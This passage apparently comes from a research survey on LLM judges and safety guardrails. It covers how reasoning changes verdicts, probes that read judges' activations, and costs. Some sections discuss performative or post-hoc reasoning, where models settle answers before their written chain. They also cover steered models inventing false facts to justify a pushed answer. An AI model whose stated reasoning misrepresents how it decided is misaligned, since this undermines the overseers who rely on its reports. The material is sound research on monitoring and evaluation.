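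*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gives an example of longer reasoning changing individual decisions without changing overall agreement with the reference grades. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs twice, first with about 2,400 tokens of reasoning and then with about 10,400. It agreed with the reference grades on 84% of the proofs both times, but ten decisions flipped, five into agreement and five out of it. For gpt-oss-120b, raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased agreement from 72% to 84%, so at least 12% of its decisions must have changed.

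Both comparisons are between less reasoning and more. The best figures comparing a judge with and without reasoning come from Jayarao and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B. The overturn rate, which combines the items it judged correctly only with thinking and those it judged correctly only without, was 18% on RewardBench's reasoning items and 27% on difficult chat. Thinking corrected about ten verdicts for every new error on the reasoning items, and between five and six on difficult chat.

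Some verdicts that change after reasoning would have changed without it. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-using agents, found that rerunning a judge on the same input flips 6 to 9% of its verdicts. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), models judging computer programs changed 10 to 12% of their verdicts when they reviewed them. The rate was nearly the same whether they saw other judges' arguments, only the other judges' verdicts, or nothing new. If reasoning overturns 12% of verdicts, most of those changes could therefore be noise.

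On moral questions the overturn rate is lower. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, turning on thinking mode changed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Each verdict was the majority of three answers, and those answers disagreed with each other on up to 7% of scenarios. The ethical theory the models named as their basis changed more often, in 9 to 19% of scenarios. These questions have no agreed answers, so nobody can tell which changes were corrections and which were errors.

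### A safety filter trained with and without reasoning

The argument that reasoning does not change the decision is most fully developed for guardrails, models that check messages to and from a chatbot for harmful content. A guardrail is much like a pointwise judge with a few fixed labels. Several recent guardrails write a reasoning chain before choosing a label. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested what happens without the chain.

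Na trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 127,465 examples from GuardReasoner, a guardrail that reasons. Each example has a reasoning chain and labels for whether the request was harmful, whether the model complied and whether the response was harmful. Na trained one copy on the chains and labels and the other on the labels alone, with the same settings and number of passes through the data. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three tasks, drawn from 13 public test sets.

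| Model | Parameters | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The Llama row is the cleanest comparison, and its difference of 0.07 is well within the variation between training runs. T5 did much worse with reasoning, which Na attributes to errors that build up as a model continues from its own text. ModernBERT reads the whole input in both directions and outputs labels in a single pass, without writing any text. Na released this version as LeanGuard, which scored slightly higher than GuardReasoner-1B (82.05) with roughly a hundredth of the computation. But ModernBERT is also a newer model, so the lead may have little to do with reasoning.

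Na draws the same conclusion for models with 3 billion parameters, but the evidence there is weaker. GuardReasoner-3B scored 82.50, again below LeanGuard, but Na didn't train a model of that size on labels alone. The controlled result therefore covers only one small model on short labeling tasks. A model this small may also reason too poorly to benefit from reasoning, as Qwen3-0.6B did on difficult chat.

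Equal averages also don't determine how often reasoning overturns a verdict. The two Llama models could each be right on many inputs where the other is wrong, just as a judge's accuracy stays the same if reasoning corrects 60 of its verdicts and introduces 60 new errors.

LeanGuard and the reasoning guardrail differed most when false alarms had to be rare. Most messages a guardrail checks are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms blocks a lot of ordinary use. When Na set each model's threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guardrail caught 10.1%.

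Rescaling the scores can't close this gap, because recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on how the scores are ordered. The likely cause is that near-certain scores are poorly ordered, as Jedidi and colleagues found in rerankers, so averaging over several reasoning chains might recover part of the loss. The two guardrails also differ in design, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone.

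Na also trained LeanGuard with 30% of its training labels corrupted, and it still scored 80.56. Na didn't train a reasoning guardrail on corrupted labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether LeanGuard tolerates them better than a reasoning guardrail would.

### Stable verdicts and flat probes

Na goes further and argues that the guardrail reaches its verdict before it reasons, and that the chain of reasoning serves to justify that verdict. Part of the evidence is that the verdict hardly depends on which chain the model writes. When Na resampled the chains, the majority verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that a new chain changed 2.5% of a similar guardrail's verdicts on text.

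These figures compare reasoned verdicts with each other, whereas the overturn rate compares them with immediate verdicts. A judge that has to check whether 47 × 86 = 4,042 may well guess wrong if it answers at once, but if it multiplies first, nearly every chain will reach the same result because the reasoning works. In the example with 1,000 items, every chain could lead to the same 120 changes. Reasoning would then overturn 12% of the immediate verdicts, with no variation between chains.

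Disagreement between chains does set a lower limit on the overturn rate. Suppose that a share q of the chains for some item ends in A and the rest in B. Two random chains disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If the immediate verdict is A, reasoning overturns it with probability 1 − q, and if it is B, with probability q. Both are at least q(1 − q), so:

overturn rate ≥ ½ × disagreement between two chains

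A disagreement of 2.5% therefore means that reasoning overturns at least 1.25% of immediate verdicts. It puts no upper limit on the rate.

Na's other evidence comes from a probe trained to recognise a harmful verdict from the model's activations at the moment of the verdict, then applied earlier in the chain. The probe's average confidence was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end, which Na takes to mean that the decision was already fixed.

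The average forecast can stay the same during reasoning while the forecasts for individual inputs change substantially. Suppose 67 of 100 inputs end with a harmful verdict and the reasoning chain determines every verdict. Before the reasoning, a good forecast would be 0.67 for each input, since nothing yet distinguishes them. Afterward, it would be 1 for 67 inputs and 0 for the other 33, and the average would still be 0.67.

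Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove a general version of this. An accurate forecast of the final outcome already allows for everything the rest of the chain is likely to do, so its expected change is always zero:

expected next forecast, given the chain so far = current forecast

Forecasts with this property are called martingales. A flat average is consistent both with reasoning that has no effect on the verdict and with reasoning that fully determines it. Na's probe isn't a perfect forecast, and the argument applies only if the average covers inputs with both outcomes. Still, telling the two cases apart requires comparing the early reading for each input with that input's final verdict, which can't be done from the average.

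### Information and computation

Na also has a theoretical argument. Let X be the input, Y the correct label and R the reasoning chain. The model generates R from X, with some randomness from sampling, and never sees Y. For anyone who already knows X, the chain therefore contains no further information about Y:

I(Y; R | X) = 0

The term on the left is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much R would reduce the remaining uncertainty about Y.

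The equation holds for any chain that a judge writes without outside help, such as running code or searching the web. That includes the chains that made Qwen3-4B much more accurate on RewardBench's reasoning items, so a chain can be useful even when the equation holds. A chain can help by adding computation. For example, whether 8,633 is prime depends only on the number, but a judge can answer much more easily once it has written "89 × 97 = 8,633".

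Na accepts this distinction and instead bases the argument on a property of the trained model: the rate ε at which the reasoned verdict overturns the model's first impression. By definition, the chain can correct at most a share ε of all verdicts. Na expects ε to be small because training favours chains that support the verdict. However, the chains in the training data support the correct label, so where the first impression is wrong, training should push the model away from it. The argument therefore requires a measurement of ε, which resampled chains don't provide.

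Na's conclusion may still be right for moderation. LeanGuard reached 81.43 with only a quarter of the training data, and a single direction in its activations separates harmful from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.926. Both results suggest that a model can do the task in one pass. Na expects reasoning to help when a policy has several interacting rules or requires looking something up, and suggests that current guardrail benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores.

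### Early commitment outside judging

Four studies from 2026 examine the chain of reasoning to find when a model settles on its answer. They cover exam questions, mathematics, logic puzzles, simple yes-or-no questions and decisions about using tools, but none of them tests models as judges.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b answer multiple-choice questions and tried to predict the final answer at each step of the chain. They used a probe to read the model's activations. They also cut the chain short, forced an answer and compared the probabilities of the four options. In a third method, another model read the text so far and reported which option, if any, the chain had settled on.

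On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, but the text didn't reveal the answer until later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The difference between the two benchmarks was clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for gpt-oss-120b, which also showed some performative reasoning on GPQA-Diamond.

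Even on MMLU, the chain sometimes changed the answer. One question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the Python 2 answer with about 90% confidence. At step 38 the chain covered the difference between the two versions, and both the probe's prediction and the answer changed. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. These chains had fewer than half as many reconsiderations per step as the rest.

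Early in the chain, the probe was less accurate for smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, it started near chance. Most judges that researchers have tested are closer in size to these models than to DeepSeek-R1, so they may depend more on their chains.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning chains after every sentence and forced an answer each time. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13 to 23% of the chain, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%.

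One experiment changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains by up to 5 to test whether the text on each side of the boundary mattered. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Share of numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

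The early numbers clearly matter more, but the comparison is uneven. The model was given the whole chain when the late numbers were wrong but only the first part when the early ones were, so it had no later text in which to recover from an early mistake. When half of the late numbers were changed, 28% of the answers changed, so the text after the boundary has some effect.

Scalena and colleagues kept only chains where the model was wrong without reasoning and much more confident in the correct answer with it, so reasoning helped in every case they studied. Their results can show where in the chain the help comes from, but not how often reasoning overturns the model's answer.

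*CRoS* (2026) points out a further problem with cutting a chain short. Doing so removes information along with the reasoning, so the answer may change only because the model has lost an intermediate result it needed.

A forced answer can also be a poor predictor of the answer a model would reach if it kept reasoning. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points at which a small reasoning model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, and inserted a sentence claiming that a wrong answer was correct. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32% of the time, but when the model continued reasoning, it finished with the right answer 94% of the time, about as often as without the false claim.

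Without such interference, the model rarely lost a correct answer. When it continued reasoning from 379 points where it already had the correct answer, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, and most of the losses came from a few problems. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that correct answers sometimes become wrong with more reasoning, more often than random sampling would explain.

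### Replacing the chain and steering the model

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained a probe to predict the answer from the activations just before the first word of reasoning. For correct answers, they then replaced the chain of thought with either three dots or an edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range over the five models.

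| Task | AUROC of the probe | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The probe was weakest on logical deduction, where the models generally gained most from reasoning. This fits the idea that they work out those answers in the chain of thought. On anachronisms, the models rarely needed the chain to reach their answer, but a misleading chain changed it more than half the time. So reasoning can change an answer that was already present before the reasoning began.

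Replacing the model's reasoning with dots roughly measures what reasoning corrects, since it shows how many right answers the model would have missed without it. The method can't reveal errors that reasoning introduces, because Cox and colleagues started only from correct answers. The result also depends on how the reasoning is removed. On logical deduction, Qwen2.5-3B scored 72.4% when the prompt asked for a bare answer and 83.2% with reasoning, so at least 13% of the answers it got right with reasoning must have depended on it. Yet the dots changed none of the 50 answers that Cox and colleagues tested. The worked examples in the prompt still contained reasoning, which may have been enough for the model to reach the same answers.

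Cox and colleagues also steered the models by adding the direction the probe had found to their activations, which pushed them towards yes or no. This changed more answers than adding a random vector of the same size. Some of the steered chains of thought contained made-up facts that fit the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". Others gave true facts but reached a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

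Steering was applied at every token, including the answer itself, so it may have changed the answer directly rather than through the chain of thought. It also had almost no effect on gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model tested, even on anachronisms, where the probe still predicted the answer well. The paper suggests that such a model relies more on what it has written.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with other reasoning models in *Therefore I am. I Think*. Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. A probe predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUROC above 0.9. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Up to a fifth of the decisions may therefore have changed during the reasoning, although some of the mismatches are probably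 the probe's mistakes.

At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, a user asked the model to play a song, but the only available tool controlled the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

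Steering shows that an early signal can influence the decision, but not how much it does in ordinary use. Steering Qwen3-4B worked better with thinking on. On one benchmark, pushing the model towards a tool call changed 62% of decisions with thinking and 29% without it. If the decision were settled before the reasoning began, one might expect similar figures. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered at every token, so longer text received more steering, which may explain part of the difference.

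### An experiment on judges

A judge's task may resemble an easy recall question or a hard problem, depending on the pair it compares. The following experiment would measure how often reasoning changes the verdict and test whether the reasoning chain causes the change.

1. Choose open-weight judges of several sizes with a thinking mode, and pairs with known correct labels that range from easy to hard. Show each pair in both orders. Size matters because Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning has less room to improve larger judges.
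2. Take the immediate verdict with a forced read and record the total probability of the verdict tokens. Then take it again with a prefilled opening and as a short written answer, because the three may differ.
3. Sample 16 reasoning chains for each presentation. Count corrections and new errors against each version of the immediate verdict, and compare the total with how often reruns disagree.
4. Replace the chain with meaningless filler of the same length, or with one of the judge's own chains that reached the opposite verdict. Remove any statement of the conclusion first, so that the judge can't simply copy it.
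5. Train a probe on other pairs, read it before the first reasoning token, and compare each reading with the judge's immediate and final verdicts on that pair.

If the judge decides before it reasons, its immediate and final verdicts should agree on nearly every pair, apart from differences between reruns. If filler restores most of the corrections, the judge benefits from the extra computation rather than from the words. If swapping the reasoning chain changes the verdict, the judge uses the text, but given the results on anachronisms, this doesn't show that it needed the text to reach its original verdict.

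The experiment needs a fairly large set of pairs. If reasoning corrects 80 verdicts and introduces 40 new errors among 1,000 independent pairs, accuracy rises by 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 6.1 points. At the same rates, the interval for JudgeBench's 350 GPT-4o pairs would be about 0.4 to 7.6 points, and splitting those pairs by difficulty would leave too few in each group to detect a gain of that size.

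## Whether the judge knows more than its verdict shows

A judge may prefer the worse response because it never computed what it needed to tell the two apart, or because it did but its verdict depended on something else, such as length. Reasoning is a natural remedy for the first problem because it adds computation. For the second, whoever runs the evaluation could ignore the output and read the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token.

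### How a probe is trained

The usual tool is a probe. An evaluator runs the judge on pairs whose better response is already known and saves the activations at one position, often just before the verdict. The evaluator then fits one weight per number so that the weighted sum predicts the label:

p(first response is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The judge doesn't change, and the test uses pairs left out of the fitting. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes to predict the answer a model would eventually give, whereas the target here is usually the correct label, which the judge may get wrong.

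*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes the relevant information easier to find in the model's activations. The method runs each comparison twice, once ending with the statement that Choice 1 is better and once with the statement that Choice 2 is better, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. This cancels out whatever the two runs share, such as the topic. The method also subtracts the average activations for each ending, which removes the difference between the tokens "1" and "2".

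A probe can be built without labels by taking the direction in which these differences vary most. Across six datasets and four model families, such probes agreed with human raters better than token probabilities averaged over both orders did, except in the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. This is useful evidence because these probes lack the advantage over the verdict that training on labels would give them.

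### Decoding, influence and use

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish three claims:

- Decodability: a probe can predict the human label from the activations.
- Causal influence: changing the activations changes the verdict.
- Causal use: the judge based its verdict on the information that the probe reads.

A layer can contain information and affect the verdict without that information affecting the verdict. For example, a judge's activations almost certainly reveal whether a response is in French, and altering the activations at the same layer may well change the verdict. But the layer contains much other information, so the language may have played no part in the decision. Mukherjee and Sitaram provide evidence that the layer contains the information and that altering the layer changes the verdict, but they leave open whether the judge uses the information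 to decide.

### Fifty judges on adversarial pairs

Their main test uses the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the wrong response tends to look better. The table shows the average accuracy of 50 open-weight judges and the accuracy of a simple rule based on length.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 48.3% |
| Verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always prefer the shorter response | 79.9% |
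| Probe | 84.6% |
| Probe, surface features removed | 68.6% |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

Averaging over both orders lowers accuracy because it removes a position bias that had partly masked the judges' preference for longer responses.

The 39-point gap between the verdict and the probe overstates how much information the verdict leaves out. The probe was trained on labeled pairs from the same benchmark, where the shorter response usually wins, so it could have learned that pattern. Anyone with those labels could also get 54.4% of pairs right by reversing the average judge's verdicts, without using any hidden information.

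To control for this, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed everything that could be predicted linearly from length, position, formatting and a few other surface features. That cut the probe's lead over chance from about 35 points to 18. The remaining lead can't come from a linear use of the measured features, though it could come from surface features that nobody measured. The control may also have removed some real information about quality that correlated with length. On pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the averaged verdict 48.2%, which supports the view that the activations contain more than a length rule.

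Each verdict in this comparison was a forced read of a token, although the 50 judges include Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models that normally reason first. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-Small-24B answered in the expected format only 0.3% of the time. Part of the gap may therefore come from reading tokens that were not yet verdicts.

### Where the probe adds nothing

The probe's advantage varies a lot between benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for six of the eight benchmarks that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested. The length column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only response lengths.

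| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

A probe gains more over the verdict on benchmarks where length alone predicts the labels better. For a smaller version of the probe, the Spearman correlation between this gain and the accuracy of length alone was 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe only where a classifier based on length alone is right at least 75% of the time, but they want others to recheck this rule of thumb on new data.

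On JudgeBench, the probe scores 3 points higher than a verdict from one ordering of the responses, but almost no higher than the average of the verdicts from both orderings, which needs no labels. The responses in a JudgeBench pair look so alike that choosing between them mostly requires working out which answer is correct. The activations apparently contain little information about correctness that a simple probe can find.

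Probes also gave no advantage when judges scored one response at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, since there is no second response to differ in length or position. But the test was weak because neither the judges' scores nor the probes' scores correlated with the human scores on either dataset, with correlations of about zero. Both datasets cover Indian languages. The probes had only 80 human scores per dataset to learn from, and the judges may have been unable to do the task. Mukherjee and Sitaram also cite Lai and colleagues (2025), who improved individual scores by combining score probabilities from several layers.

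### Where in the model the verdict forms

To test whether activations at the verdict position affect the verdict, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each pair in both orders and copied those activations from one run into the other. They did this at ten depths and recorded the first depth at which the copy changed the verdict on most pairs. The median was 58% of the way through the model, or around layer 23 of 40.

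They then used a method called the logit lens to find the depth at which the verdict becomes readable. It converts a middle layer's activations into logits as if that layer were the last. The lens first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 91%, or around layer 36 of 40. In 34 of 39 judges, the verdict could be changed at an earlier layer than the one where it first became readable through the lens.

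These depths are approximate because they rest on 8 to 12 pairs per judge. They also differ partly because copying transfers everything at the verdict position, while the lens detects only information already in the form the output layer uses. Both depths concern the judge's own verdict, whether right or wrong. How early a verdict could be changed had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a judge gained from a probe.

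Another intervention tests more directly whether the judges use the information the probe finds. Removing the direction that represents length from the activations slightly reversed the judges' bias towards longer responses, but their agreement with human labels stayed the same. If the judges had been weighing a good measure of quality against a stronger preference for length, one would expect the removal to produce more correct verdicts. The result is some evidence that the information has little influence on the verdict.

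### Predicting position flips

A probe can also predict how the judge will behave. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) trained probes to predict position flips from a single presentation. They tested four judges on 534 JudgeBench pairs. For comparison, they trained a combined baseline on the judge's stated confidence, which response it chose, the difference in length between the responses, and the gap between the verdict logits.

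| Judge | Pairs that flip | AUROC, logit gap | AUROC, combined baseline | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The baseline should include the judge's choice because that choice can help predict a flip. If a judge usually favours the first position, a verdict for the first response is more likely to flip than one for the second. When Shaik and colleagues compared only pairs with the same choice, the probe's lead over the baseline grew to between 0.11 and 0.13, so the probe must also be using other information. Probes trained on JudgeBench also worked on MT-Bench without adjustment, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.85.

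These judges reasoned briefly before giving a verdict. Qwen3's thinking mode was off, but the prompt asked for short reasoning and a confidence score first, all within 256 tokens. The activations could therefore reflect how the written comparison had gone. The logit gap may also have been a weaker baseline than it would be without reasoning, since reasoning tends to push the verdict's probability towards 1. The experiment shows that the verdict and stated confidence leave out information about how fragile the decision is, but that information may have arisen during the reasoning.

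Predicting flips could let an evaluator skip the second presentation of pairs that look stable. Shaik and colleagues didn't measure how many judgments this would save.

### Probes against token probabilities

Gulati and Wunder had three models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions. They compared a probe with the probability of YES from the same pass through the model, to see which finds more wrong answers when a person can check only the 5% that look most doubtful. The table also shows the largest share of wrong answers that any score could find, which falls as errors become more common.

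| Model and problems | AUROC, p(YES) → probe | Errors found, p(YES) → probe | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.85 → 0.88 | 26% → 49% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.87 → 0.86 | 31% → 40% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.70 → 0.81 | 12% → 23% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.82 → 0.91 | 20% → 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.85 → 0.89 | 16% → 17% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.70 → 0.86 | 8% → 10% | 10% |

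In the first row, using the probe to choose 66 answers to check finds 39 of the 80 errors, while using p(YES) finds 21. The gain in the last row looks small only because half of Llama's answers were wrong. Almost every answer the probe flagged there was an error, so it could hardly have done better.

The written verdict would have been a much easier baseline to beat than p(YES). For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the written verdict has an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.87 for p(YES).

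Surface features explain some of the probe's lead over p(YES). After Gulati and Wunder removed seven of them, such as the solution's length and its number of digits, the probe still had a higher AUROC than p(YES) in four of the six settings. When they trained the probe on one set of problems and tested it on the other, p(YES) did better in five of six cases. The two sets also differed in numerical precision and maximum answer length, so the change in problem type may not be the only cause.

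*Calibrating LLM Judges* applies probes to judges that reason before giving a verdict. The probe uses a middle layer's activations at the last token to predict whether the verdict is correct. On JudgeBench, its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for a score based on token probabilities, and it beat that score for every judge. Its lead over the judges' stated confidence was small, with the two within 0.02 for five of the seven. The prompt also told the judges to express any doubts in their reasoning, so the probe may partly be detecting doubts already in the text.

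The gain in calibration was larger. For a Qwen judge with 32 billion parameters, the expected calibration error on JudgeBench was 0.06 for the probe and 0.11 for stated confidence. But the probe had learned from labels how often the judge is right, while stated confidence had not been corrected this way. On RewardBench, where the same judge was right 94% of the time, the error was 0.11 for the probe and 0.03 for stated confidence. The probe underestimated how often the judge was right because it had learned mostly from harder comparisons.

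### Correctness or the model's own opinion

A probe that predicts whether an answer is correct may instead be detecting the model's own judgment of the answer, since that judgment is usually right. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates correctness from the model's judgment by examining cases where they conflict. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics and film questions and then judged their own answers. Lu kept only the confident judgments and compared correct answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it accepted.

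Lu trained simple probes on correctness labels in one subject and applied them to the other. In all eight comparisons, the probes scored the wrong answers higher, in line with the model's opinion, although a probe for correctness should score the correct answers higher.

This could help explain why probes for correctness often transfer badly. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that their probe may be tracking the judge's opinion. The probe in the LLMBar result can't just be repeating the verdict, because it is right on most pairs where the verdict is wrong. But it, too, was trained on the benchmark it was tested on. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes transferred poorly to other benchmarks, and training on several benchmarks together gave their best result, a gain of 3 points.

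### What this implies for reasoning

A probe can read only what the model has already computed. If a judge has to trace a program before it can tell which response is correct, its activations before the trace may not contain the answer. Results on JudgeBench fit this account. Probes averaged 55% accuracy across Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges, while two of the reasoning judges in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, the 32B Qwen model and gpt-oss-20b, chose correctly about 80% of the time. The comparison is uneven because many of the 50 judges are much smaller than these two.

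Probing and reasoning both seem to work on LLMBar, since thinking also made Qwen3-4B much more accurate on RewardBench's difficult chat items, most of which come from LLMBar. But reasoning may not recover the information the probe reads, because a judge that reasons can check each response against the instruction, while the probe learns from labels which activation patterns predict the better response. To find out, researchers would have to train a probe on activations from before the reasoning and check whether it is already right on the pairs that reasoning later corrects.

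The need for labels also limits where probes are useful:

| Study | Examples used for training | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | 256 or 3,349 in the comparisons with other methods | Human preferences |
| Shaik and colleagues | 534 | The judge's own verdicts in both orders |
| *Calibrating LLM Judges* | 4,000 | Correct answers and human preferences |
| Gulati and Wunder | About 6,900 to 7,500 per probe | Correct answers |

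Flip prediction takes the least work because it needs no human labels, only a second run of each training pair. An evaluator who has human labels can also use them to train the judge. With 256 labels, light fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 55% to 72% in one of Mukherjee and Sitaram's comparisons, while a small probe reached 63%. Both methods usually require open weights. If a commercial judge returns only text, an evaluator can still ask it for reasoning but can't train a probe.

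## What each readout costs and when reasoning is worth paying for

Published estimates of how much reasoning increases the resources needed for a verdict range from less than double to about a hundredfold. Most of the spread comes from which resources researchers count. With a long prompt, a judge that writes 800 tokens does only modestly more arithmetic than one that writes a single token, but it needs 800 sequential steps instead of one.

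### One judgment, three ratios

Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens and the judge writes either one token or 800. Models normally cache their intermediate results, so the judge processes the prompt once and then only the newest token at each later step. The pass over the prompt already yields the first output token. With P prompt tokens and T output tokens, the computation relative to a single-token readout is:

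computation ratio = (P + T − 1) / P = 2,799 / 2,000 = 1.4

Commercial providers charge more for output than for input. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token:

price ratio = (P + 5T) / (P + 5) = 6,000 / 2,005 = 3.0

The third ratio is the number of sequential steps, which is 800 to 1.

The computation and price ratios depend heavily on prompt length. With a 200-token prompt and the same 800 tokens of output, a reasoned verdict takes 5 times the computation of a single-token readout and costs about 20 times as much. Sampling ten reasoning chains on the 2,000-token prompt to measure confidence takes 5 times the computation of a single-token readout and costs 21 times as much, even if the provider processes and bills the prompt only once.

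Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, list GPT-4.1 at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those prices, 100,000 judgments with 2,000 input tokens each cost about $600 in total if each has one output token, and $1,560 if each has 800.

How much longer a reasoned verdict takes than a single-token one depends on how many judgments the server handles together. A graphics processor can work on all the prompt tokens at once, but it has to load the whole model from memory again for each output token. If processing the prompt takes as long as ten later steps, an 800-token reasoned verdict takes (10 + 799) / 10 = 81 times as long as a single-token one. A server that handles 50 judgments together loads the model once per step for all 50, so each later step takes about as long as before, while processing the prompts takes 50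 times as long. The ratio then falls to (500 + 799) / 500 = 2.6.

In measurements, the speed gained by reasoning internally depends on how much text the model still writes and on batch size. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) compares LR-GUARD, a safety classifier that keeps its reasoning in its internal activations, with the model it learned from, which writes its reasoning out. Both ran on the same processor. When only the decision is needed, LR-GUARD is 133 times as fast on single requests and 23 times as fast in batches of 50. If it also writes its usual structured answer, it is 19 and 11 times as fast, and if it reconstructs the reasoning as text, it is 3.5 and 4.6 times as fast.

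### What the published ratios count

Jayarao and colleagues counted arithmetic operations and put the overhead of Qwen3's thinking mode at under 2 times. The first formula predicts a low figure for pairwise prompts, which contain two whole responses.

Na gives the figure of about 100 for LeanGuard, again as a ratio of computation. The formula behind it is:

cost ratio ≥ (T + 1) × (1.24 billion / 0.395 billion)

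T is the length of the reasoning chain, and the fraction compares the sizes of the two models. This formula counts a full pass over the input for every generated token, as if the model cached nothing. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 279 output tokens for the reasoning guardrail GuardReasoner-1B. With caching and a 512-token input, GuardReasoner-1B needs (512 + 278) / 512 × 3.1 = 4.8 times as much computation as LeanGuard, and more of that difference comes from model size than from reasoning. The hundredfold figure is much more plausible as an estimate of waiting time on single requests.

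In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B generated 3.4 times as many tokens with reasoning as without it on a set of safety comparisons, and 11.2 times as many on a set of general instructions. These ratios understate the gap between reasoning and a single-token readout, because their non-reasoning judge still writes a short explanation before its verdict. If that explanation takes 100 tokens and the reasoning takes 600, reasoning uses 6 times as many tokens as the non-reasoning judge but 600 times as many as a single-token readout.

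### Where reasoning improves the verdict

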